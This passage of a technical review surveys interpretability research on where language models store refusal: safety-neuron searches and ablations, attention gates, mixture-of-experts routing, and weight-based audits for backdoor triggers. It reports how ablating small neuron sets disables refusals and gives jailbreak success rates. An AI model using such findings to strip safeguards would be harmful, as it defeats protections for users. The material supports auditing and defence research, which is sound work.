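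The third problem is that the paper never mentions the gate in Llama's MLP. It describes every MLP as two matrices with GELU or SiLU between them, which is correct for the small model, but Llama's MLP has three matrices. The paper doesn't specify whether Llama's "first" matrix is the gate matrix or the up matrix. This matters because changing the gate weights alters when a neuron opens, while changing the up weights alters the size and sign of what an open neuron contributes.

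The null-space argument is also harder to apply to a gated layer. If the change adds a new pattern to the up matrix's output, closed gates can block most of it before it reaches the down matrix. If it adds a new pattern to the gate matrix's output, the effect depends on the up matrix's output, which multiplies it. Analysing the gate and up matrices separately, then measuring the product of their outputs on safe and unsafe prompts, would show whether the explanation that fits a plain GELU network also holds for SwiGLU.

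## Searches for the neurons and experts that carry refusal

Training against toxicity made small changes across most of a model's neurons. Searches for the neurons behind refusal tend to suggest more concentrated changes, because disabling or adjusting a small set, from fifty neurons to a few percent of the total, can markedly change refusals. Both results can hold for the same model, because a behaviour can depend on a component that training barely changed.

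### How a search works

A search first ranks neurons by some contrast, then intervenes on the highest-ranked ones. The intervention is necessary because a neuron may respond to harmful requests without affecting the answer. For example, a neuron that detects the word "poison" fires on both dangerous requests and first-aid questions, and may only help predict related words.

The simplest contrast is between harmful and harmless prompts. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, averaged each neuron's activation at the last token of each prompt and took the difference:

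$$\delta_i = \bar a_i(\text{harmful}) - \bar a_i(\text{harmless}).$$

One study selected the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons with the largest absolute difference and set their activations to zero. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead ran the same text through a model before and after safety training, and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed.

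Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, contrasted a harmful prompt with a slightly garbled copy that the model recognizes less well. They multiplied the change in a neuron's activation by the neuron's direct effect on the first word of the answer:

$$I_i = (d \cdot v_i)\,\Delta a_i .$$

The direction $d$ raises the scores of refusal words such as "Sorry" relative to words such as "Sure". A neuron ranks highly only if the garbling changes its activation and the neuron pushes the answer towards or away from refusal.

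Two studies treat a gated neuron's gate and up readings as separate units. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear classifier on these readings to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and kept the readings with unusually large positive weights. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested each reading separately and discarded those that also respond strongly to ordinary exam questions.

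In a sixth study, *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defined a neuron as a row or column of any weight matrix, including the attention matrices. They kept the neurons whose removal noticeably changed a layer's output on every harmful query they tried, without using harmless prompts for comparison.

| Study | Selected units | Intervention | Main result |
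|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2.9–5.7% of MLP neurons | copy activations from the tuned model | restores about 90% of its safety score |
| Zhao and colleagues, safety neuron tuning | about 0.5% of rows and columns | set to zero | harmful answers rise from 4–37% to 83–87% |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | clusters of gate and up readings | train only these | jailbreak success falls from 44.5% to 1.1% |
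| Herring and colleagues | 0.1% of MLP neurons | set to zero | refusals fall by 36–98% |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 MLP neurons, or 0.014% | set to zero | refusal wording changes on 80% of prompts |
| Zhao and colleagues, Tripwire | 0.14–0.23% of readings in Qwen2.5 | hold at their average for harmful prompts | jailbreak success falls to 2% or less |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the studies count different units and several chose the size of the set in advance. Herring and colleagues fixed the set at 0.1 percent. Tripwire set a budget of 2,500 readings for most models, because harmful and harmless prompts differed detectably on almost every reading and a significance test alone excluded very little. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues added neurons until the effect levelled off, at about 20,000 neurons for Chen and colleagues and 37 for Liu and colleagues, who then used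 50.

### Ambiguous signs in gated neurons

Gating makes some of these rankings harder to interpret, because flipping the signs of a neuron's up weights and value vector together changes nothing.

NeST and Tripwire both keep only readings that rise on harmful prompts. This makes sense for gate readings, because a higher reading opens the gate, but it is arbitrary for up readings, because a neuron whose up reading falls on harmful prompts can have the same effect with the opposite value vector. The filter probably discards about half of the relevant up readings.

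The ambiguity also undermines part of Liu and colleagues' account of Qwen3-4B. They divide its 50 neurons into 22 "gatekeepers", whose value vectors promote refusal words, and 28 "amplifiers", whose value vectors point the other way and supposedly suppress compliance. But Qwen3-4B uses SwiGLU, so activations can be negative, and an amplifier with a negative activation promotes refusal just as a gatekeeper with a positive one does. Fifty coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 22 to 28 about half the time. The choice of the 50 neurons is sound, because flipping the signs of both the activation and the value vector leaves $I_i$ unchanged, but the two roles are probably an artefact of arbitrary signs in the weights.

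### Copying activations from a tuned model

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then applied DPO with harmlessness data. At each step of an answer, they ran the safety-tuned model on the text so far and copied the activations of its top 20,000 neurons into the model that had only instruction training. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had no effect.

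The reported recovery of over 90 percent appears to be based on a comparison of final safety scores. On the BeaverTails prompts, the patched models recovered 102, 97 and 81 percent of the improvement from DPO in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, compared with 81, 82 and 71 percent on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. That is a large effect for about 5 percent of the neurons, but 20,000 neurons are a lot for an auditor to inspect.

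The experiment provides limited evidence about where safety training is stored, for two reasons. As in the toxicity studies, the copied activations carry the effects of every change in earlier layers, so they don't show which neurons training altered. The experiment also used (IA)³, which learns multipliers for activations and leaves the original weights unchanged, and applied it only to the MLP layers. Training could therefore make existing neurons stronger or weaker, but it could not give them new read weights or change attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of full fine-tuning on safety neurons is unknown.

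The selected neurons aren't used only for safety either. About 15,000 of them also ranked highly when the researchers trained the models for helpfulness. Copying the helpfulness-trained model's activations into these shared neurons made the safety-trained model more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The top neurons' value vectors promote tokens with no evident connection to safety, such as food-related words for one neuron and closing brackets for another.

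### Training only the selected neurons

If a few neurons matter for refusal, developers might strengthen a model's safety by training only those. Zhao and colleagues did this with their safety neurons, setting all other gradients to zero and training for one pass over 50 refusal examples. The average success rate of harmful requests, including three kinds of jailbreak, fell from 65.5 to 2.0 percent in Llama-3-8B, with no loss on general benchmarks.

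The result did not hold on a harder test. Behrouzi and colleagues applied the method to ten other models and tested them on 1,000 jailbreaks from a different collection. On average, jailbreaks succeeded 50.4 percent of the time against the modified models, compared with 44.5 percent against the originals. The method clearly helped two small Llama models but made seven of the ten worse.

Their own method, NeST, groups the selected readings into clusters that respond to similar prompts. All readings in a cluster share one trainable vector $u$, which the method adds to their read weights:

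$$w_i' = w_i + u_{c(i)},$$

where $c(i)$ is the cluster of reading $i$. This is a form of low-rank adaptation in which one of the two thin matrices is fixed in advance and records only which reading belongs to which cluster. NeST reduced jailbreak success to 1.1 percent with an average of 0.4 million trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning reached 1.0 percent by training 7.6 billion, and ordinary low-rank adapters of rank 1 reached 7.6 percent.

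During safety tuning, readings in the same cluster received similar gradients, as the gradient formulas predict. Each token moves all the read weights in a layer along the same line, so readings that respond to the same tokens tend to accumulate similar gradients.

NeST shows that changing a small, well-chosen part of the MLP layers is enough to produce strong refusals. The method freezes everything else, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would change the same part.

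### Refusal wording and harmful content

The smallest reported set of safety neurons controls less than it first seems to. Liu and colleagues found these 50 neurons among the 350,208 MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B. Setting them to zero reduced the advantage of refusal words over compliance words by 64 percent, whereas removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2 percent. When they copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless prompts, the model refused all six.

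The researchers then had the ablated model answer 520 harmful requests. About 80 percent of the answers changed form, but only three gave harmful content, and all three included a disclaimer. In 57 percent of cases, the model replaced its usual formula, such as "I can't help with that", with a warning that the act was illegal or dangerous. These warnings persisted even after the researchers ablated 500 neurons. In a separate test in the same paper, they counted 12 of 14 refused prompts as switching to compliance. That share is close to the 80 percent that changed form in the larger test, so they probably counted any answer without the refusal formula as compliance.

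A measurement based on the first word, or on a list of refusal phrases, would therefore exaggerate how much safety these neurons carry. The same caution applies to the results of Herring and colleagues, who ablated 0.1 percent of neurons in eight instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Refusals of 100 harmful prompts fell in every model, from 87 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 90 to 58 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. A second AI model rated how fully the answers complied with the requests. Its scores rose by an average of 31 percent for the Qwen models but only 6 percent for the Llama models, even though refusals in the Llama models fell by 37 to 68 percentage points. Apparently, the Llama models often stopped refusing without giving much more harmful answers.

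Herring and colleagues also searched the base version of each model, before any instruction or safety training. The base models had neurons in similar layers that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but ablating them changed refusals little. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns an existing detector into a gate for refusal. Ablation is a weak test of this, because the base models refused only 2 to 35 percent of the prompts even with the neurons intact. Amplifying the neurons is a better test, and in base models it changed the topic of the text without producing refusals.

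### Early, middle or late layers

The searches disagree about where in the network the safety neurons are.

| Study | Models | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | layers 29–35 of 36 |
| Herring and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B | roughly the last tenth |
| Zhao and colleagues, Tripwire | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | most in layers 12–16 of 32 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Tripwire | Qwen2.5-7B | most in layers 15–21 of 28 |
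| Zhao and colleagues, safety neuron tuning | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | first 10 of 32 |
| Zhao and colleagues, safety neuron tuning | Llama-3-8B | first 16 of 32 |

The ranking methods explain much of the disagreement over layers. Differences between models can't explain all of it, since Llama models appear in the early, middle and late groups. Liu and colleagues score a neuron only by its direct effect on the output words, so an early neuron that works through later layers scores low. Herring and colleagues rank by the raw difference in activation, which favours layers where activations are large. Tripwire ranks readings by the probability that a harmful prompt produces a higher value than a harmless one. This ranking doesn't depend on the size of the activations, and it favours the layers where the two kinds of prompt are easiest to tell apart.

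Zhao and colleagues inferred the early location by removing safety neurons cumulatively. When they started from the first layer, refusals had almost completely broken down by layer 10 or 16. When they started from the last layer, refusals continued until nearly all the safety neurons were gone. The early neurons were therefore necessary for refusal in this test, but most of the late ones were not. About 77 percent of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat were in attention, where the MLP-only searches could not have found them.

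These locations may be successive stages of one process, in which early layers interpret the request, middle layers represent it as harmful and late layers choose the words of the refusal. Measurements of the *refusal direction*, usually defined as the difference between a model's average residual stream on harmful and on harmless prompts, also support the middle stage. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the best layer for extracting this direction was layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 23 in Gemma-2-9B, both before and after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have built on a distinction that the base model already made at that depth.

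### A trigger in the attention layers

Evidence that these stages depend on one another comes from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) used matched pairs of sensitive and ordinary prompts to look for the components that turn a recognized sensitive topic into a refusal. Frank tested political censorship in Chinese models as well as harmful requests, so not all the evidence concerns safety training.

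In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the signal that a prompt is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16. A single head in layer 17 then acts as a gate, and heads in later layers, including 22 and 23, push the output further towards refusal. The gate contributes less than 1 percent of the direct effect on the output, so a search for the largest contributors misses it. Frank identified it by swapping one head's activation between the two prompts of a pair. Of the ten heads tested this way, it had the strongest combined effect in both directions.

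Switching off the gate then weakened five of the six later heads tested. It weakened three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B. But the swaps had small effects. Replacing the gate's activation in Qwen3-8B closed only 1.1 percent of the measured difference between sensitive and ordinary prompts.

The interventions had even less effect on whole answers. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 prompts with its gate head switched off. Refusals fell to 18 of 30 only when Frank intervened on 26 heads across several layers, and the equivalent intervention in Gemma stopped only one refusal. The gate helps start the refusal process, but the models have other routes to refusal.

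*How Alignment Routes* presents less evidence for a general pattern than its ICML 2026 abstract suggests. The abstract reports the same motif in twelve models from six laboratories, but the current full text gives the complete analysis for only three models and describes the results in the other nine as candidate heads that do not establish a shared mechanism.

MLP layers supply about 23 percent of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen3-8B, and the activation function could shape only that part directly.

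### What the concentration depends on

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training objective affects where refusal ends up in a model. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three separate ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the second was supervised fine-tuning on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and the third was ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a frozen reference model. They then used activation patching to measure how much individual attention heads and whole MLP layers promoted or suppressed refusal.

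In Llama, a single attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after ordinary supervised training, and it worked against refusal, with a score of −0.33. After training with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 dominated with a score of +0.90, and after ORPO the effect was spread across several MLP layers. In Gemma, all the tested components had similar effects after supervised training and ORPO, but after training with reasoning the effects were uneven and MLP layers dominated. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated under all three objectives.

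ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it was trained on a separate collection of 11,179 prompts, whereas the two supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless. Some of the difference between ORPO and the supervised methods may therefore come from the data. The pattern also changed between the two supervised methods, which are a cleaner comparison.

The result also bears on whether DPO's drift penalty causes safety changes to spread. In Llama, ORPO and supervised training gave different patterns, one diffuse and the other concentrated. A drift penalty can't explain that difference, because neither method compares the model with a frozen copy. But the patching measured attention heads and whole MLP layers, so a layer with one strong effect could still depend on thousands of its neurons.

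Architecture also matters, but the searches found no sign that the activation function is the reason. When Liu and colleagues ablated the top 50 neurons in several models, the advantage of refusal words fell by 61 percent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Both Gemma models have GELU gates, so the gate function can't explain the difference between them. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of a drop in Gemma-2-9B to an extra normalization step after its MLP layers and to later attention that cancels the neurons' signal.

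Every model in these searches has a gated MLP with a smooth activation function. The results therefore show how much concentration can vary with the same gate function, but not whether ReLU gates or exact zeros would change it. Differences in objective and model family are large enough to hide a modest effect of the activation function unless an experiment holds both fixed.

### Why refusal looks localized and toxicity reduction distributed

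A behaviour can depend on a small part of the network that training did not change. Suppose a late neuron promotes refusal whenever a "harmful request" signal in the residual stream exceeds 10. In the base model, a request produces a signal of 5, so the model answers it. Fine-tuning then changes 1,000 earlier neurons so that each adds 0.01 more to the signal. The signal rises to 15, so the late neuron fires and the model refuses.

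Ablating the late neuron now removes the refusal, although its weights have not changed. Undoing the change to any one of the 1,000 earlier neurons lowers the signal only from 15 to 14.99, with no visible effect. A researcher searching by ablation would conclude that one neuron carries the refusal, while a researcher comparing weights would conclude that the change is spread over a thousand, and both would be right about what they measured.

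Liu and colleagues report evidence that real models resemble this example. They compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction and safety training, and found that every change above their threshold was in attention. None of the 50 neurons their method identified overlapped with the changed weights. They suggest that training altered attention so that it sends safety signals through existing MLP neurons.

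The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if no MLP weight passed the threshold, no set of MLP neurons could have overlapped with the changes. A threshold on single weights also excludes small changes that add up across many weights, which is the pattern the toxicity studies found in GPT-2. The comparison shows only that the bottleneck is not where the largest weight changes are.

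Refusal also differs from toxicity in how it unfolds in a response. A model usually commits to refusing in its first few words, so a handful of neurons in late layers that favour "Sorry" can have a decisive effect, whereas toxicity depends on word choice throughout a passage. The experiments also had different aims. Yang and colleagues looked for all the activation changes needed to reproduce DPO's effect, while most researchers studying refusal look for the fewest neurons whose removal disrupts it. Chen and colleagues came closest to Yang's approach in their study of general safety, and they needed 20,000 neurons, 400 times as many as Liu and colleagues.

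Researchers could compare the two behaviours fairly by training one model on both and applying every method to each. If the bottleneck explanation is right, ablation should find a small set of neurons that carry refusal, but the weight changes for refusal should be about as widespread as those for toxicity.

### Mixtures of experts

Training a mixture-of-experts model can also change its router. The model can then become safer by sending harmful requests to experts that already respond safely, while the experts that responded unsafely stay unchanged. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this an alignment shortcut in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*.

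They tested for it in OLMoE, a model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. After fine-tuning all the weights for safety, they forced the tuned model to use the original model's routing while it processed the prompt. They ran the same test on a model trained with their own method, which first repairs selected experts with the router frozen and then adjusts the router. The table gives the share of harmless responses to three published kinds of jailbreak.

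| Jailbreak | Original model | Fully tuned | Fully tuned, original routing | Repaired experts | Repaired experts, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the original routing, the fully tuned model kept between 27 and 49 percent of its safety improvement. Full tuning therefore changed more than the router, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, but much of the improvement depended on the new routing.

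Part of the drop may have another cause. Full tuning adjusts the experts and the router together, so restoring the old routing creates combinations of experts that were not tuned to work together. The paper's own method repairs the experts with the router frozen, which prepares them for this test. The rerouting was also modest, since the experts most associated with successful jailbreaks were still active 82 to 85 percent as often as before. Randomly changing the routing by the same amount would show how much of the drop comes from the mismatch between experts and routing alone.

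Liang and colleagues also tested whether the repaired experts carry the new behaviour. Restoring their original weights reduced the share of harmless responses from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced it only to 0.92. The random control is weak because the method trains only selected experts, so most randomly chosen ones had changed little or not at all. Copying the repaired experts into the original model was more informative. It raised the share of harmless responses from 0.10 to 0.74, so most of the repair was in those experts, which made up about 10 to 15 percent of each layer. Most of the experts selected for training were in the first four layers, where routing varied most between batches.

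Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, asked how much of the refusal signal a single expert contains in gpt-oss 20B, OLMoE and Mixtral. Subtracting the refusal direction from a whole layer's output suppresses many refusals, and they measured how much of this effect a direction computed from one expert's output could reproduce. It reproduced 78 percent on average when they chose the best layer and token position for the expert, but only 54 percent at the location that worked best for the whole layer. The remainder presumably comes from attention, other experts and earlier layers, whose outputs the whole-layer direction also includes.

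An expert's output may carry a strong refusal signal only because its input already did, so the signal doesn't show that fine-tuning stored refusal in that expert. Marbut and colleagues also computed the refusal directions by running every token through every expert, including experts the router would normally have skipped. Some experts may therefore produce a usable refusal direction but rarely take part when the model refuses.

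The router's preferences did not reliably show which experts gave effective directions. An expert that the router chose much more often for harmful prompts did not necessarily output a strong refusal signal. Liang and colleagues also selected experts by how often the router used them, but they looked for experts that are unusually active when a jailbreak succeeds, which is when refusal is missing. Both findings can hold because the experts that need repair may not be the ones where an existing refusal is easiest to detect.

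## Attempts to read behaviour from the weights of gated, bilinear and sparse models

The searches for refusal neurons all ran the model on chosen prompts, so they could reveal only the behaviour that those prompts trigger. A model might refuse every request in a test suite and still comply when a request contains a secret phrase that someone trained it to recognize. A safety behaviour is auditable if a reviewer with the weights can tell where the model implements it and whether it is intact, without relying only on test prompts.

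A reviewer can check that a model is unchanged by comparing its file's checksum with the developer's. Checking is harder when someone has legitimately trained the model further, for example on medical text. Nearly every weight may have changed slightly, and the reviewer needs to know whether the model still refuses the requests it was originally trained to refuse.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that transplanted weights between models. In both model families tested, refusal depended mainly on MLP layers, and layers 8 to 11 repeatedly mattered most. As the paper acknowledges, the experiments show where the models store refusal but not how they compute it. A reviewer who found changes in layer 9 would still need to test the model with prompts to learn whether the changes did any harm. Several research groups have tried to use a layer's weights to work out what it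 computes, and their success depends heavily on the architecture.

### Two reading directions and one writing direction

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the angles between the gate weights $g$, the up weights $u$ and the value vector $v$, so their method needs no input text. They count two vectors as related if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Value vector compared with up weights | Value vector also related to gate weights | Value vector unrelated to gate weights |
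|---|---|---|
| Similar | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some of the direction it detects. The conditional versions do the same to the direction that $u$ reads, but only when the gate detects a different direction. An orthogonal output neuron writes a direction that it doesn't read.

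The classes depend on the cosine between $u$ and $v$, but ignore the sign of the cosine between $g$ and $v$ because flipping the signs of $u$ and $v$ together leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Suppose a direction $h$ in the stream represents a harmful request and a perpendicular direction $r$ represents refusal. Take a SwiGLU neuron with $g = h$, $u = -r$ and $v = -r$. A reviewer who looked only at the value vector $v$ would conclude that this neuron suppresses refusal.

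Now suppose the stream contains 2 units of $h$ and 3 of $r$. The gate reading is 2 and the up reading is −3, so the activation is about −5.28, and multiplying it by $-r$ adds 5.28 units of refusal. The neuron's up weights and value vector have a cosine of 1, so it is correctly classified as conditional enrichment, and a flip would not change that.

Even when a neuron is classified correctly, its class can be misleading if the gate is smooth. If the stream contains −1 unit of $h$ instead of 2, SiLU gives −0.27, the activation is 0.81, and the neuron removes 0.81 units of refusal. With a ReLU gate, the neuron would do nothing. Gerstner and Schütze found a real example in a depletion neuron for the word "again" in the last layer of OLMo-7B. When "again" is already a weak candidate for the next word, the gate is slightly negative and the neuron reinforces the word instead of removing it.

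Across twelve gated models, conditional enrichment neurons were common in the early and middle layers, and depletion neurons became more common towards the last layers. Earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT, which have plain MLPs, found similar suppressing neurons mostly in early layers. A map of neuron types from a plain model may therefore not hold for a gated one, though gating may not be the reason, since these models also differ in other ways.

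The classification gives little information about most neurons, since about three quarters of those in Llama-3.2-3B are orthogonal output neurons. Gerstner and Schütze's detailed case studies cover neurons that promote or suppress particular words, but include no ablations or safety behaviour.

The classes would probably also miss most changes from safety fine-tuning. In the toxicity experiments, value vectors rotated by only about 8 degrees from their originals (a cosine of about 0.99). If the up weights rotated as little, the angle between $u$ and $v$ could change by at most about 16 degrees, so only neurons already near a class boundary would change class.

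Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use a finer method that splits each neuron's weights into several concepts. They score every token in the vocabulary against a weight vector, then rotate the vector slightly until a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest score near zero, which tends to indicate a single concept. They then set those tokens aside and search for the next concept.

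The results were tested with a language model, which wrote a description of each concept and then text that did or did not match it. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the concept's neuron activated more strongly on matching text for 71 percent of concepts, compared with 25 percent for a random baseline. The share was 46 percent in one layer of Gemma-2-2B-it and 47 percent in another.

Avrahamy and colleagues searched for concepts using only the weights, but the descriptions also drew on examples from 2 million tokens of text. On the input side, they analysed the gate weights and not the up weights, so the concepts indicate when a gate opens but not whether the neuron then adds or subtracts its value vector. Both models were instruction-tuned, but the researchers sampled 100 random neurons per layer and did not look for refusal. They could test the method on a safety behaviour by applying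 it to the 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues linked to refusal wording in Qwen3-4B.

### Bilinear layers

A SwiGLU neuron computes $(g\cdot z)(u\cdot z)$ and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $g\cdot z$. Because this factor changes with the input, the weights alone don't determine how strongly two input directions interact. A bilinear layer has no such factor, so its interactions can be read from the weights. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) uses this to analyse whole layers exactly.

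Choose any output direction $d$, such as one that favours refusal words. The amount that the layer writes along it is

$$d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(z) = \sum_i (d\cdot v_i)(g_i\cdot z)(u_i\cdot z) = z^\top Q\, z, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_i (d\cdot v_i)\,(g_i u_i^\top + u_i g_i^\top).$$

Each entry of the matrix $Q$ gives the effect of one pair of input coordinates on the chosen output. Stacking these matrices for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers that fully describes what the layer computes. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ for a neuron doesn't change $Q$, so $Q$ doesn't have the sign ambiguity of single neurons.

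Because $Q$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $b_j$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and the output becomes a sum of separate terms:

$$z^\top Q\, z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(b_j\cdot z)^2 .$$

If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a reviewer can focus on a few input directions even when thousands of neurons contribute.

Pearce and colleagues found such a case in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature promotes positive words after phrases such as "not bad". Let $n$ measure the presence of a negation and $s$ the presence of negative sentiment. The layer needs something like the product $ns$, which is large only if both are present, and this product equals

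$$ns = \tfrac12\left(\frac{n+s}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n-s}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 .$$

If only one of the two is present, the terms cancel. The product therefore has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The trained layer had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Their eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation overall, and 0.76 when the feature was active.

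A harmful request can have the same structure as negation, since "design a bomb" is unsafe only because it combines "design" with "bomb". But Pearce and colleagues picked the negation circuit as a clear example, and they did not study refusals.

Pearce and colleagues' closest experiment to an audit used a classifier with a hidden rule, which labelled an image "true" if it resembled a secret picture of the digit 1 or that picture's negative. Earlier researchers had used the dataset and a hint to work out the rule in a conventional network. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, and they could see the secret picture in its largest eigenvector without using any input data. This worked because the network was shallow and its output had an obvious meaning.

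In a deep language model, a reviewer first has to choose a meaningful output direction for each layer. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Training them requires text, so the analysis again depends partly on data. For refusal, a reviewer could use the difference between the output weights for "Sorry" and "Sure", but this direction is meaningful mainly in late layers, and it would capture refusal wording more than the recognition of harm.

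Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, showed how to trace eigenvectors back from layer to layer, but the number of branches grows exponentially with depth, and the procedure doesn't cover attention.

The language results extend beyond the smallest model. In models with 12 and 16 layers trained on web text, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most of the tested features with a correlation above 0.75. Each approximation covers only a single layer, and most of the features have no explained circuit.

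Performance seems to be a smaller obstacle. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. When the attention blocks were also replaced with a bilinear form, training needed about 4 percent more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and parameters, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than standard attention. The bilinear variants did much worse at the scale of the smallest GPT-2, and Riggs attributes this to training settings tuned for the standard design.

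A developer might not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg report that fine-tuning on a small amount of data can convert TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model, into a bilinear one. Nobody appears to have used such a conversion to study refusals. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, found only three substantive works on interpretability.

### Checking whether a function has changed

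Bilinear models also allow a more direct test of whether a behaviour is intact. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares the tensors of two models instead of their raw weights. Its score is a form of cosine similarity that equals 1 only if one model's outputs are a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input. Reordering neurons or flipping signs without changing the function does not affect the score.

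They tested it on a one-layer bilinear network that classifies photographs of house numbers. During part of its training, 10 percent of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and the label 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96 percent of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent. They then measured how sharply each kind of similarity separated the checkpoints from before and after the training with diamonds.

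| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensors, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensors, only the part that produces the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but a reviewer can do this only if they already know that the diamond is the trigger. The tensor comparison used no images and still pointed to the affected digit.

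Another of their experiments resembles the loss of a safety behaviour through later training. The researchers added the digit 9 to the training data, removed it, and added it again. The part of the tensor that produces 9 closely followed these changes. After the removal, it resembled the same part in the network that had never seen a 9. Further training on all ten digits left it similar to that part in the network that had learned 9.

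This comes closer to an "is it intact?" check than any other weight-reading result, but it needs a trusted earlier version of the model. The score averages over random inputs that treat all directions equally, but real text probably uses some directions far more. The score might therefore barely drop after a change that matters only for a few harmful requests, and drop a lot after a harmless change in unused directions. The language experiment used a two-layer model with attention but no MLP layers, and tracked it through ordinary pretraining. The method can't handle SwiGLU or softmax attention, so it doesn't apply to current safety-tuned models.

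### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the GELU neurons of the GPT-2 design but removed most of the connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also kept only one activation in four.

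Sparsity addresses a problem with reading the weights of dense models. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes interference weights, which link features that never interact on real data. They arise because a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Large interference weights can suggest a mechanism that doesn't exist. If a neuron has only a few connections, a reviewer can check each one.

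The researchers trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

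The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The two neurons and the parts of the head that the circuit uses have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think a reviewer might understand them without knowing the task in advance.

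In another circuit, the model tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause errors, and the model did choose the wrong closing bracket on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. If a reviewer could read refusals in this way, they might find weaknesses that no test prompt had yet exposed.

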